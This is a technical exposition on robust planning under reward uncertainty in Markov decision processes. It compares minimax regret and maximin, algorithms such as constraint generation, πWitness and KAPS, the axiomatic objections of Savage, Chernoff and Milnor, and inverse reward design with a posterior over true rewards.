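The best plan made before the start is to go in $s_0$ and stay in $s_1$. Going in $s_0$ loses 1 if $t = 0$, and staying in $s_1$ loses 1 if $t = 1$. Only one of these losses can occur, so the maximum regret is one half. An agent that waits to see its state and then solves the problem goes with probability 3/4 in $s_0$ and 1/4 in $s_1$. Its maximum regret, judged from the start, is three quarters.

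### Deterministic policies

Many designers prefer deterministic policies, but finding the best one is NP-hard even with two reward functions and known transitions. Suppose an agent starts in one of $n$ states at random and acts once. In state $i$, one action gives reward $a_i$ under $r_1$ and zero under $r_2$, and the other gives zero under $r_1$ and $a_i$ under $r_2$. A deterministic policy splits the amounts $a_i$ into two groups, and its maximum regret is proportional to the larger group's total. Minimising that regret would determine whether the amounts can be split into two groups with equal totals, which is the NP-hard partition problem. A randomised policy avoids this difficulty by choosing each action with probability $1/2$ in every state. The best achievable value is the same under both reward functions, so the construction also shows that deterministic maximin planning is NP-hard.

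### Polytopes and the adversary's problem

When $R$ is a polytope, the linear program above needs one constraint for each corner, and there can be too many corners to list. For maximin, duality avoids listing them because the opponent's problem, minimising $r \cdot f$ over $R$, is itself a linear program.

The regret adversary's problem is not a convex optimization problem. $V^*(r)$ is the largest of many linear functions of $r$, so regret is convex in $r$, and the adversary has to maximize it. A search that moves between neighbouring corners of the reward set can stop at one that beats its neighbours and miss another with higher regret. The same difficulty appears in the product $r \cdot g$, because the adversary chooses both factors. Finding $g$ for a fixed $r$ is an ordinary MDP, and finding $r$ for a fixed $g$ is a linear program, but the joint problem is not convex.

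Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy for a polytope of reward functions is NP-hard, according to Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010). There is therefore probably no efficient method that works for every polytope, although particular problems may still be tractable.

### Generating constraints as needed

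Most corners never matter, because the adversary would not choose them against any sensible policy. The algorithm that Regan and Boutilier published in 2009 therefore starts with few constraints or none and adds them one at a time:

1. Solve the master problem. This is the linear program for a finite list, restricted to the reward functions generated so far. It returns a policy $f$ and a value $\delta'$. The adversary has fewer options here than in the full game, so $\delta'$ is at most the true minimax regret.
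2. Solve the subproblem. It computes the maximum regret of $f$ over the whole polytope and returns the reward function $r$ that causes it, along with $V^*(r)$.
3. Compare the two numbers. If the maximum regret of $f$ equals $\delta'$, then $f$ is a minimax-regret policy and the algorithm stops.
4. Otherwise add the constraint $\delta \ge V^*(r) - r \cdot f$ to the master problem, with $f$ again a variable, and return to step 1.

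The gold case can be worked by hand. With no constraints, the master problem may return any policy, say the Road, with $\delta' = 0$. The subproblem gives the Road a regret of 44 on good ground, which adds the constraint $\delta \ge 44 - 44q$. The master problem then returns $q = 1$, the Field, again with $\delta' = 0$. The subproblem gives the Field a regret of 11 on bad ground, which adds $\delta \ge 11q$. With both constraints, the master problem returns $q = 0.8$ and $\delta' = 8.8$. The subproblem also gives a regret of 8.8, so the algorithm stops.

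The master problem is nearly an ordinary MDP and solves quickly. Almost all the work is in the subproblem, which Regan and Boutilier write as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. They avoid the product $r \cdot g$ by describing the adversary's policy with on-off switches. For each state-action pair, a switch $I_a(s)$ is 1 if the adversary takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if not, and exactly one switch is on in each state. The program maximises the adversary's value minus $r \cdot f$. Its other variables are the reward function, the adversary's value $V(s)$ in each state, and the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking $a$ in $s$ and then continuing. The constraints tie them together:

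$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) \le Q(s,a) + M\,\big(1 - I_a(s)\big).$$

$M$ is a constant large enough that the inequality has no effect when its switch is off. When the switch is on, the inequality keeps $V(s)$ from exceeding the value of the chosen action. All the constraints are linear, but there is one switch for each state-action pair, and the solution time can grow exponentially with the number of switches.

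Regan and Boutilier simplify the subproblem to a linear program by letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting $V$ is no longer the value of any real policy, because a fractional switch leaves part of the constant $M$ in the constraint on $V$. But the reward function it finds is still in $R$, so the planner can solve the ordinary MDP for that function and use its true optimal value in the new constraint. Every constraint is then valid, but the subproblem may not find the adversary's best reply. The algorithm can therefore stop too early, and the value it returns is only a lower bound on minimax regret. Solving the exact subproblem once for the final policy restores the guarantee.

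The experiments used random MDPs with five actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and independent reward intervals. On 20 MDPs with ten states, the gap between the master problem and the subproblem shrank quickly in the early rounds, so a planner who accepts a small gap can stop early. The running time of the exact method grew faster than linearly in the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier conclude that it is feasible only for small MDPs. The relaxed version was far faster, taking under three seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions in which two servers shared three units of computing resource. Its error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average, and its error in the maximum regret of a given policy did not grow with the number of states. These errors are averages over random problems small enough to solve exactly, so they give little evidence about the worst error or about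 large structured problems. Computing maximin policies for comparison took much less time than either version.

### Policies that are optimal for some reward function

Regan and Boutilier (2010) replaced the mixed-integer program with a list of policies. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in $R$, which is stricter than the usual definition. For example, the 80% mix in the gold case is nondominated in the usual sense, because no other policy is at least as good on both grounds, but it is not optimal on either.

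The adversary always plays a policy that is optimal for the reward function it has chosen, so only nondominated policies, whose set is written $\Gamma$, need to be considered. If the planner has a list of $\Gamma$, it can solve the subproblem with one small linear program for each $g$ in $\Gamma$, which finds the reward function in $R$ that gives $g$ the largest advantage over $f$. The planner then takes the largest of these advantages. On random MDPs with three to seven states, this method was roughly ten times faster than the mixed-integer version. It also outperformed a single large linear program over all of $\Gamma$, proposed by Xu and Mannor, which took more than 100 seconds when $\Gamma$ had over 1,000 members.

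All of this requires $\Gamma$, which Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm computes. The algorithm starts a list with the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward function. For each policy on the list and each state-action pair, it considers the deviation of taking that action once and then following the policy. It uses a linear program to search $R$ for a reward function under which the deviation has a higher value than every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that function and adds the optimal policy to the list. The list is complete when no such reward function exists for any deviation. The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and $\Gamma$, so minimax regret is tractable for any class of MDPs in which $\Gamma$ stays reasonably small.

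The size of $\Gamma$ depends mostly on how many independent numbers describe the reward. With two numbers, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average size of $\Gamma$ only from about 3.5 to 11. With 64 states, increasing the count of numbers from four to eight raised the average size from about 10 to over 6,000, and the average running time of πWitness rose from under five seconds to more than 22 hours. A reward function that depends on a few features of the state is therefore much easier to handle than one that can vary freely from state to state.

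A planner can instead use only part of $\Gamma$. For a partial list, define the error $\varepsilon$ as the largest gap, over all reward functions in $R$, between the best achievable value and the best value on the list. The regret computed from the list is then at most $\varepsilon$ too low, so adding $\varepsilon$ gives a valid upper bound on the true regret. A year later, Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* gave an algorithm for controlling this error. Each policy on the list is the best one listed for some region of $R$, and each region is a polytope. The error is convex within a region, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm checks the corners, solves the MDP at the one with the largest error, adds the optimal policy to the list and repeats until $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In their tests, 500 policies brought the error below 1% of its initial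 value, and 2,000 brought it to nearly 0.1%. The method also suits a planner who is questioning a user about the reward. As the answers shrink $R$, some policies stop being optimal for any remaining reward function, and dropping them makes room for new ones without slowing the computation.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, sped up the search for the full set of nondominated policies. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of $R$, and together these regions cover $R$. A policy is optimal when no one-step deviation increases its value. This condition is a set of linear inequalities in the reward, so the borders between regions are flat. From each region it reaches, the algorithm crosses every border, solves the MDP on the other side and records the policy if it is new. It reaches every region because they are all connected.

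πWitness has to compare each deviation with every policy found so far, and so it slows down as the list grows. Crossing a border takes the same time however long the list is, which makes the total time linear in the size of $\Gamma$. Oh and Kim also tried a cheaper version that follows random straight lines through $R$ and solves no linear programs to find the next region. On MDPs with 64 states and four reward numbers, $\Gamma$ had about 10,700 members on average. The cheap version got within 10% of the true minimax regret in 19 seconds, compared with 147 for πWitness, although it needed ten times as many policies. It got within 1% in 33 seconds, which πWitness did not manage in 20 minutes.

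$\Gamma$ can contain as many as one policy for every way of assigning actions to states, and no algorithm can list it quickly when it is huge. All the methods so far also assume known transitions. If the transitions are unknown, a policy has a different occupancy measure under each transition model, and regret is no longer the difference $r \cdot g - r \cdot f$ for fixed $g$ and $f$.

### Regret one step at a time

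Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, allow both rewards and transitions to be uncertain. Their starting point is a recursion for the regret of a policy in a single known MDP. They work with costs and a goal state, but in terms of rewards it reads

$$\mathrm{reg}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\,V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\ \mathrm{reg}(s')\Big].$$

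$Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The difference $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ is therefore the value lost by taking $a$ instead of an optimal action, and the regret of a policy is the expected sum of these losses along its path.

Rigter and colleagues take a finite list of possible MDPs and solve a game backwards, one step at a time. At each step the agent picks an action, and the adversary picks the MDP that maximizes the regret. Regan and Boutilier had rejected this kind of decomposition because it gives the adversary too much power. In the example with $s_0$ and $s_1$, the recursion finds the right plan but puts the maximum regret at 1 instead of one half, because the adversary can choose $t = 0$ in one state and $t = 1$ in the other. The result is a valid upper bound, but it may be far too high, and in other problems the policy may also be needlessly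 cautious.

Rigter and colleagues claim that the method is exact when the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the rest. The claim fails for agents that can randomise. In a problem with one state, two actions and a single step, where each reward is independently 0 or 1, the adversary moves after seeing the action and can always make the other action the better one. The recursion therefore gives every policy a regret of 1, but choosing each action with equal probability has a true maximum regret of one half. The recursion overstates regret because, although it compares each action with the best alternative under one reward function, it lets the adversary use a different function for each action.

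They handle dependent uncertainty by letting the adversary change the MDP only once every $n$ steps, while the agent commits to a plan for $n$ steps at a time. A larger $n$ brings the game closer to the true problem, but every sweep requires solving a mixed-integer program for each state, and the size of these programs grows exponentially with $n$. They tested the method on medical treatment, a rescue robot and an underwater glider navigating by 12 hourly forecasts of the currents off Norway. It generally achieved lower maximum regret than the alternatives, except for an exact mixed-integer program for deterministic policies that Ahmed and colleagues published in 2013. With larger $n$ it beat that program too, because its plans can depend on the time step, unlike those of Ahmed and colleagues. The exact program also failed to solve the medical problems within ten minutes.

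### Exact search over deterministic policies

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) return to exact solutions in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. They also allow uncertain transitions, given as a finite list of MDPs, but consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. They prove that the problem is NP-hard by building one MDP for each clause of a logical formula, so that a policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. The MDPs in this proof differ in their transitions, but uncertain rewards alone also make the problem NP-hard, by the partition argument above.

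Their algorithm, KAPS, is a branch-and-bound search. It divides the set of policies into ever smaller groups and discards a group once it can show that no member beats the best policy found so far. Each group consists of the policies that obey certain restrictions, such as "take action $a$ in state $s$" or "never take action $a$ in state $s$". The search rests on three steps:

- To bound a group from below, KAPS finds the best value that each MDP allows under the restrictions and subtracts it from the unrestricted optimum. The largest of these shortfalls is a lower bound on the regret of every policy in the group, since it lets each MDP have its own policy.
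- To find good policies early, KAPS averages the rewards and transitions of all the MDPs, solves the result and computes the maximum regret of its optimal policy.
- To split a group, KAPS takes the undecided state that this policy visits most. One half of the group must take the policy's action there, and the other half must not.

Lutz and colleagues gave each method five minutes on each of 13 problems. KAPS achieved the lowest maximum regret on 11 of them, and the program of Ahmed and colleagues was better by 0.01 on the other two. KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine problems and the older program on three. On a taxi problem with 501 states, KAPS reached a maximum regret of 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the older program and 38.9 for the method of Rigter and colleagues with $n = 3$. The comparison with Rigter and colleagues' method is not quite fair, because Lutz and colleagues allowed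 only policies that ignore the time step, and Rigter and colleagues credit much of their method's performance to using it. On a grid with 64 states and five possible layouts of holes in the ice, KAPS could not rule out a policy with a maximum regret about 20% lower than that of the one it had found.

Three of the 13 problems are versions of a maintenance task in which only the rewards are uncertain, with 18 possible combinations of repair and replacement costs. KAPS solved the 501-state version in nine seconds, while the older program found an equally good policy but could not prove it optimal. If the agent may randomise, this is the easy case from the start of the section, and solving 18 ordinary MDPs and one linear program gives an exact solution. Its maximum regret is the same as or lower than that of the KAPS policy.

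Lutz and colleagues consider the ban on randomising mild, because small sets of deterministic policies often had no regret on their problems. This does not hold for single policies. On the smallest ice problem, the best deterministic policy had a maximum regret of 1.00 when the agent could earn at most 1, so every deterministic policy does about as badly as possible in some layout.

The small sets belong to a different problem, which KAPS was designed to solve. For example, a rescue team can train for only a few plans but will learn which routes are blocked before it sets out. KAPS prepares $k$ policies and assigns each possible MDP to one of them. Adding a second policy removed all the regret on two kinds of problem, including the ice grid, and substantially reduced it on the rest. An agent that never learns the true reward function cannot use this method because it would not know which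 policy to pick.

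## How zero points, units and extra options change the answer

Maximin and minimax regret both assume that numbers from different reward functions can be compared. Adding a constant to the value of every policy under a reward function, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, doesn't change how that function ranks policies, so a designer usually has no reason to prefer one version to another. But if one reward function in the set changes in this way and the rest stay the same, the rule may choose a different policy.

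### Moving the zero point

Take the gold case and subtract 60 from both totals on good ground.

| Reward function | Road | Field |
|---|---|---|
| bad ground | 6 | −5 |
| good ground, original | 6 | 50 |
| good ground, minus 60 | −54 | −10 |

The Field is still 44 better than the Road on good ground. But maximin switches from the Road to the Field, because the Road's guaranteed value falls from 6 to −54 while the Field's falls only from −5 to −10. The regrets stay the same, because the best achievable total on good ground also falls by 60.

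Such shifts are easy to make by accident. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, subtracting 6 from the reward of every state-action pair lowers the value of every policy by 60. A less obvious way to shift the values is to choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and add $\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each $r(s,a)$. By the conservation law for occupancy measures, this lowers the value of every policy by the average of $\Phi$ over the starting states. Two designers can therefore write very different reward tables that agree on every comparison between policies but have different zero points.

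Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* when planning for the worst of several reward functions sampled from a posterior. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, which are numbers that describe a state. If the features are shifted so that one of two actions has all-zero features, that action is worth 0 under every sampled function, and the agent takes it unless the other action is better under all of them. The zero point of a feature is typically arbitrary, so the agent's choice is arbitrary too. They also prove that shifting the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, so the evidence used to infer the reward functions does not determine where zero should be.

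The choice of zero points can largely determine which policy maximin selects. Suppose that a policy $f$ is optimal for some weighted average of the functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and that each function is shifted so that $f$ is worth 0 under it. With the same weights, any other policy has an average value of at most 0, so it is worth 0 or less under at least one function, and $f$ is a maximin policy. In the gold case, the Road is optimal when good ground has a probability of 0.2 or less, the Field when it has 0.2 or more, and every mix of the two at exactly 0.2. Suitable zero points can make any of these a maximin policy. If a planner declines to state probabilities and uses maximin, the policy may therefore depend on where the zero points were set.

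### Regret as maximin with a different zero

Savage (1972) complains in *Foundations of Statistics* that maximin can make evidence useless, and this complaint also depends on zero points. He imagines a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one has a payoff of −1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old one has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Maximin recommends buying, whatever any test of the ladder shows, because no plan can do better than −1 if the ladder is defective and only a plan that always buys is sure of −1.

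Subtracting 2 from both totals for a sound ladder makes buying worth −3 and using the old one −1. The best achievable total is then −1 whether the ladder is sound or not. If a free test gives the right answer nine times out of ten, following it guarantees an expected total of at least −1.9, while always buying guarantees only −3, so maximin uses the test result with the new zero point.

The same repair works in general. For each $r$ in $R$, subtract the best achievable value $V^*(r)$ from the value of every policy, and then apply maximin:

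$$\max_{f \in F}\ \min_{r \in R}\ \big[\,r \cdot f - V^*(r)\,\big] \;=\; -\min_{f \in F}\ \max_{r \in R}\ \big[\,V^*(r) - r \cdot f\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is minus the minimax regret, and the same $f$ solves both problems. Minimax regret is therefore maximin after a shift that makes the best achievable value of every reward function zero. Adding a constant to every value under $r$ changes $V^*(r)$ by the same amount, so the constant cancels and minimax regret does not depend on the original zero points. In the gold case, the shifted totals on bad ground are 0 for Road and −11 for Field, and on good ground they are −44 for Road and 0 for Field. The maximin plan now crosses the Field with probability 0.8.

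For a polytope of reward functions, the subtraction generally produces a curved, non-convex set, so the single linear program that solves maximin no longer applies.

Another of Savage's examples, from Hodges and Lehmann, shows the effect of the shift. A person watches $n$ tosses of a coin with an unknown chance $p$ of heads, names a number $\hat p$, and pays $(1-\hat p)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $\hat p^2$ if it is tails. The expected fine is $(\hat p - p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term doesn't depend on the number named, and it is largest at $p = 1/2$. Under maximin, the person therefore names one half regardless of the tosses. When the shift removes the second term, the person's answer depends on the tosses, and the remaining expected loss is at most $1/\big(4(1+\sqrt n)^2\big)$. After 100 tosses that is about 0.002, compared with up to 0.25 for always naming one half.

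Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that a set of axioms due to the mathematician John Milnor still leads to maximin when the possible payoffs in different states of the world overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the same axioms also permit rules that ignore those states. Subtracting 60 in the gold case creates this situation, because it puts both totals on good ground below both totals on bad ground. Maximin then depends only on the totals on good ground, but the axioms also permit rules that depend only on the totals on bad ground.

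### Changing the units

In the original gold case, multiplying the good-ground totals by 0.1 gives 0.6 for the Road and 5 for the Field. The Road's regret on good ground falls from 44 to 4.4, while the Field's regret on bad ground stays at 11, so a minimax-regret agent that cannot randomise switches from the Field to the Road. If the good-ground totals are multiplied by $k$ and the agent can randomise, it crosses the Field with probability $4k/(1+4k)$, which is 80% for $k=1$ and 29% for $k=0.1$. Changing the units can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

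Rescaling can change the maximin answer too. In this case, an agent that cannot randomise stays on the Road, but one that can randomise now crosses the Field 35% of the time instead of never. The Road is now worth only 0.6 on good ground, so mixing in some of the Field raises the guarantee to 2.1. In the version with 60 subtracted, multiplying the good-ground totals by 0.05 makes even an agent that cannot randomise switch from the Field back to the Road.

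Assigning probabilities to the reward functions and maximizing expected value removes the dependence on zero points, since a shift adds the same amount to every policy's average, but the answer still depends on units. If both kinds of ground are equally likely, the Field averages 22.5 and the Road 6. If the good-ground totals are multiplied by 0.1, the Field averages 0 and the Road 3.3. Multiplying one function by $k$ has the same effect as multiplying its odds by $k$, so a probability for a reward function means little until the function's scale is fixed.

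In the coin example, dividing the loss under each $p$ by $p(1-p)$ makes the plain proportion of heads the minimax estimate. Without that division, the minimax estimate is pulled slightly towards one half. Statisticians who disagree about which estimate to use may be disagreeing about the units in which to compare errors at different values of $p$.

### Adding an option nobody takes

Suppose that a third route opens in the gold case, a Detour worth 40 on bad ground and −10 on good ground.

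| Route | Value, bad ground | Value, good ground | Regret, bad ground | Regret, good ground | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 6 | 34 | 44 | 44 |
| Field | −5 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Detour | 40 | −10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Without the Detour, the maximum regret was 44 for the Road and 11 for the Field, so an agent that cannot randomise took the Field. With the Detour available, the agent takes the Road, although neither older route has changed and the agent does not use the Detour. The Detour raises the best achievable total on bad ground from 6 to 40, which adds 34 to the regret of both older routes there. Bad ground was already the Field's worst case, so the Field's maximum regret rises to 45. The Road's worst case is still good ground, so its maximum regret stays at 44.

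An agent that can randomise would take the Detour 43% of the time and cross the Field otherwise, so it is no surprise that adding the Detour changes its plan. But even an option the agent never takes can change how it randomises. If a Ridge worth −1,000 on bad ground and 55 on good ground replaces the Detour, the agent never takes the Ridge, yet it crosses the Field 89% of the time, compared with 80% when neither extra option is available. Savage shows that when there are more options, adding one the agent never takes can make it abandon every option it was using for others that were already available.

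Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones. Maximin and expected-value planning avoid this problem because they score each policy without reference to the others. In an MDP, the options are all the possible policies. If a robot that plans by minimax regret gains a new action in one corner of a building, and that action is attractive under one reward function, the robot's behavior everywhere else can change.

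### The objections of Chernoff and Milnor

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. In Savage's retelling, it makes no sense to recommend one act from a short menu and then a different act from that menu after more options are added. That would be like telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. Chernoff listed properties that a rule for such decisions should have. With finitely many states of the world, no rule has all of them, and if one is dropped, only the rule that treats every state as equally likely has the rest.

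Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, which came out in print in 1954, also studied the rules through axioms. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list axioms of this kind, among them that a bonus paid in one state of the world should not affect the choice, which maximin violates, and that an added option should not affect the ranking of the old ones, which minimax regret violates. The conflict is deeper than a shortage of good rules. Here are five conditions on a rule that ranks policies:

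- Adding a constant to all values under one reward function changes nothing.
- The ranking of two policies does not depend on what else is available.
- Relabelling the reward functions changes nothing.
- Listing a reward function twice changes nothing.
- A policy that is worth less than another under every reward function ranks below it.

No rule satisfies all five. Each policy can be written as the list of its values, such as $(1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$. Adding 1 to the values under the second function turns these into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which differ only in the labels, so the two policies tie. Listing the second function twice then gives a tie between $(1,-1,-1)$ and $(0,0,0)$. By the same argument, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$ also tie with $(0,0,0)$. Adding $(-1,1,-1)$ to both sides of the tie between $(1,-1,-1)$ and $(0,0,0)$ only changes the zero points, so $(0,0,-2)$ ties with $(-1,1,-1)$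 and hence with $(0,0,0)$. Adding $(-1,-1,1)$ to both sides of this new tie makes $(-1,-1,-1)$ tie with $(-1,-1,1)$ and hence with $(0,0,0)$, which contradicts the fifth condition.

Maximin violates the first condition and minimax regret the second. Expected-value planning violates the fourth if the probabilities are equal and the third if they are unequal. The fourth condition is open to dispute because, if each reward function stands for a person's view, a view counts the same whether one person or a hundred hold it. Savage calls his minimax rule for groups "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, gives restrictions on the decision problem under which an iterated form of minimax regret has eight desirable properties that none of the common criteria has. He also shows that these restrictions cannot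 be dropped.

Savage accepted Chernoff's example but denied that it was fatal to minimax regret. He said he knew nobody who claimed that the rule selects the best act. He saw it as a rule of thumb for situations in which "best" is impractical to define, since a person who could rank all acts consistently and sensibly would in effect already have probabilities. He added that the behaviour looks natural in a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck, because the members who wanted goose now have a stronger complaint against chicken. This group argument helps justify minimax regret when the reward functions represent people with claims on the outcome, but does little to justify it for a robot with one designer whose wishes are unclear.

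Boutilier and colleagues concede the violation but defend the rule because it limits how much better the user of their product recommender could have done. They report that some clients of automated purchasing systems insisted on such a limit because they did not want to miss a better deal, even if the odds of that were low. How much a client could miss depends on what else was for sale, which justifies a guarantee that changes with the available options. It does not explain why the Detour should make anyone think better of the Road.

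The economist Charles Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, notes Chernoff's objection but still uses minimax regret. He values it because it keeps the choice close to the best one in every state, whereas maximin is conservative. In his example, a planner knows the success rate of an old treatment and has trial results for a new one. Maximin gives everyone the old treatment no matter how many trial patients recover. The minimax-regret choice is close to picking whichever treatment has the better record. But Manski also cites a 2009 result by Stoye that minimax regret also ignores the data when patients differ in a continuous characteristic and the planner assumes no link between the outcomes of similar patients.

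### Remedies and what they assume

Range normalisation rescales each reward function so that its worst achievable value becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. Finding the worst value requires solving one more ordinary MDP, with reward $-r$. The zero points and units of the original functions then have no effect, and maximin and minimax regret agree because the best achievable value is always 1. Normalisation also discards all information about the stakes. When two reward functions rank two routes in opposite orders, each route scores 1 under one function and 0 under the other, so the answer is always to flip a fair coin. That is a questionable hedge in the gold case, and in the lava case it means the agent crosses ruinous ground half the time to avoid a possible loss of 4.

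Under range normalisation, adding a new best or worst option can also change the choice. If a Cliff worth −1,000 on either ground is added, an agent that cannot randomise takes the Field in the gold case and the Road in the lava case, as it would under ordinary minimax regret. The Cliff gives both functions nearly the same range, so dividing by the range hardly changes their relative sizes. The method assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally under every function, and that gap depends on the worst thing the agent could do.

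Relative regret divides the shortfall by the best achievable value, $\big(V^*(r) - r \cdot f\big)/V^*(r)$. This removes the dependence on units but brings back the dependence on zero points. In the gold case, the Field's relative regret on bad ground is 11/6, or 1.83, and the Road's on good ground is 44/50, or 0.88, so an agent that cannot randomise takes the Road. Adding 100 to all four totals changes these figures to 0.10 and 0.29, so the agent takes the Field, even though the addition doesn't change the choice under ordinary maximin or ordinary minimax regret. Relative regret makes sense only if zero has a meaning of its own, as it does for profits or lives saved, and the best achievable value is always positive.

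A fixed reference point sets one policy's value to zero under every reward function and measures the others from there. The result does not depend on the original zero points, and adding options does not change how the existing policies compare as long as the reference stays the same. But maximin then strongly favors the reference policy, which wins unless another policy beats it under every function. In the gold case, the Field is worth −11 or +44 measured from the Road, so maximin takes the Road. Measured from the Field, the Road is worth +11 or −44, so maximin takes the Field. Using stopping as the reference suits a robot that can always stop safely, but it assumes that stopping is equally acceptable under every function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in their Lavaland test world, and the results differed substantially.

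A reference point does not fix the units, but a second one can. If two anchor outcomes have the values 0 and 1 under every reward function, each function has a definite scale. Regan and Boutilier translate their questions into gambles, which can work this way. If a user is indifferent between some outcome and a gamble with a 30% chance of the better anchor and a 70% chance of the worse one, that outcome has the value 0.3. This measures one person's preferences, but using the same anchors for reward functions that stand for different aims assumes that the difference between the anchors matters equally under all of them. Savage made a similar assumption for his groups, whose members share one utility function and differ only in their probabilities. The assumption is easy to defend if the reward functions differ only about facts, such as how much repair the Field would cause, with repair and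 delay both priced in euros. If they differ about whether a trampled meadow matters at all, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay it is worth.

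## Inverse reward design and worst-case planning over a posterior

The rules so far all start from a given set of reward functions. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds such a set from the one reward function a designer wrote. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a mobile robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works on test maps that contain only those terrains, but the robot then operates in a place with lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her function gives it is unintended, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

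Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's function as evidence about the true reward, interpreted in light of the training maps she used it on. She chose it because it produced good behaviour on those maps, so it supports every true reward under which that behaviour is good, including many that punish lava severely. Inverse reinforcement learning draws a similar inference from a person's behaviour rather than from a reward function they wrote.

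### From a written reward to a posterior

Rewards in this model are weighted sums of features. A trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states and actions in one run, has feature counts $\phi(\xi)$, which add up the features of every state it visits, and its reward is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. Alice's proxy has weights $\tilde w$ and the true reward has unknown weights $w^*$. The designer expects the robot to choose trajectories with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w \cdot \phi(\xi))$, so that it usually takes good ones. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts that result in the training environment $\tilde M$. The true value of the robot's training behaviour is then $w^* \cdot \tilde\phi$, and the model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the higher this value is:

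$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}.$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at the job. At $\beta = 0$ she picks a proxy at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks one of the best. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ is the integral of the numerator over all the proxies she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule turns the model round and gives the posterior over the true weights, where $P(w)$ is the prior:

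$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

Suppose the training map has a shortcut across three cells of grass and a detour that avoids grass but takes two extra steps, each with reward −1. Alice can write a proxy for either route, and she writes the one for the detour. Each grass cell has the same reward, which is −1 or 0 with equal prior probability. If it is −1, the detour is worth −2 and the shortcut −3, so with $\beta = 1$ Alice writes the detour proxy with probability $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+e^{-3}) \approx 0.73$. If it is 0, the shortcut is worth 0 and the probability is only 0.12. The posterior probability that grass has reward −1 is therefore 0.86, and with $\beta = 3$ it is above 0.99. The detour is worth −2 in both cases, so the numerators are equal, and without the normalising constants in the denominators the robot would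 learn nothing from Alice's choice.

In a real problem the constant is very hard to compute. The integral covers every possible proxy, finding the behaviour that each proxy produces requires solving a planning problem, and the result is different for every candidate $w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One draws a sample of weight vectors $w_i$, solves the planning problem for each to get its feature counts $\phi_i$, and replaces the integral with a sum:

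$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_w) + \sum_i \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i).$$

The first term, which the paper prints without its exponential, uses the feature counts $\phi_w$ of a robot that optimises the candidate $w$ itself. The paper reports that including this term helped, probably because without it, if every sampled proxy produces behaviour that is poor under $w$, the sum is much too small and the posterior for $w$ much too large. Computing $\phi_w$ requires a new plan for each candidate, whereas the $\phi_i$ can be reused.

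The other approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \left[\frac{\exp(w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\int \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi}\right]^{\beta} P(w).$$

This is the posterior that a standard inverse reinforcement learning method would produce from $\beta$ demonstrations with feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations. More trust in the designer corresponds to more demonstrations. The approximation keeps only the behaviour that the proxy causes in training, which is all that the proxy was evidence for.

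### Weights that training never tested

No training map contains lava, so the lava count is zero for every trajectory the robot could take there. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero in both the numerator and the normalising constant, and its posterior equals its prior. If the prior allows any weight from −10 to 10, the posterior does too, even if Alice's function gave lava a weight of 0. The grass weight changed the robot's route in training, so its posterior is narrow.

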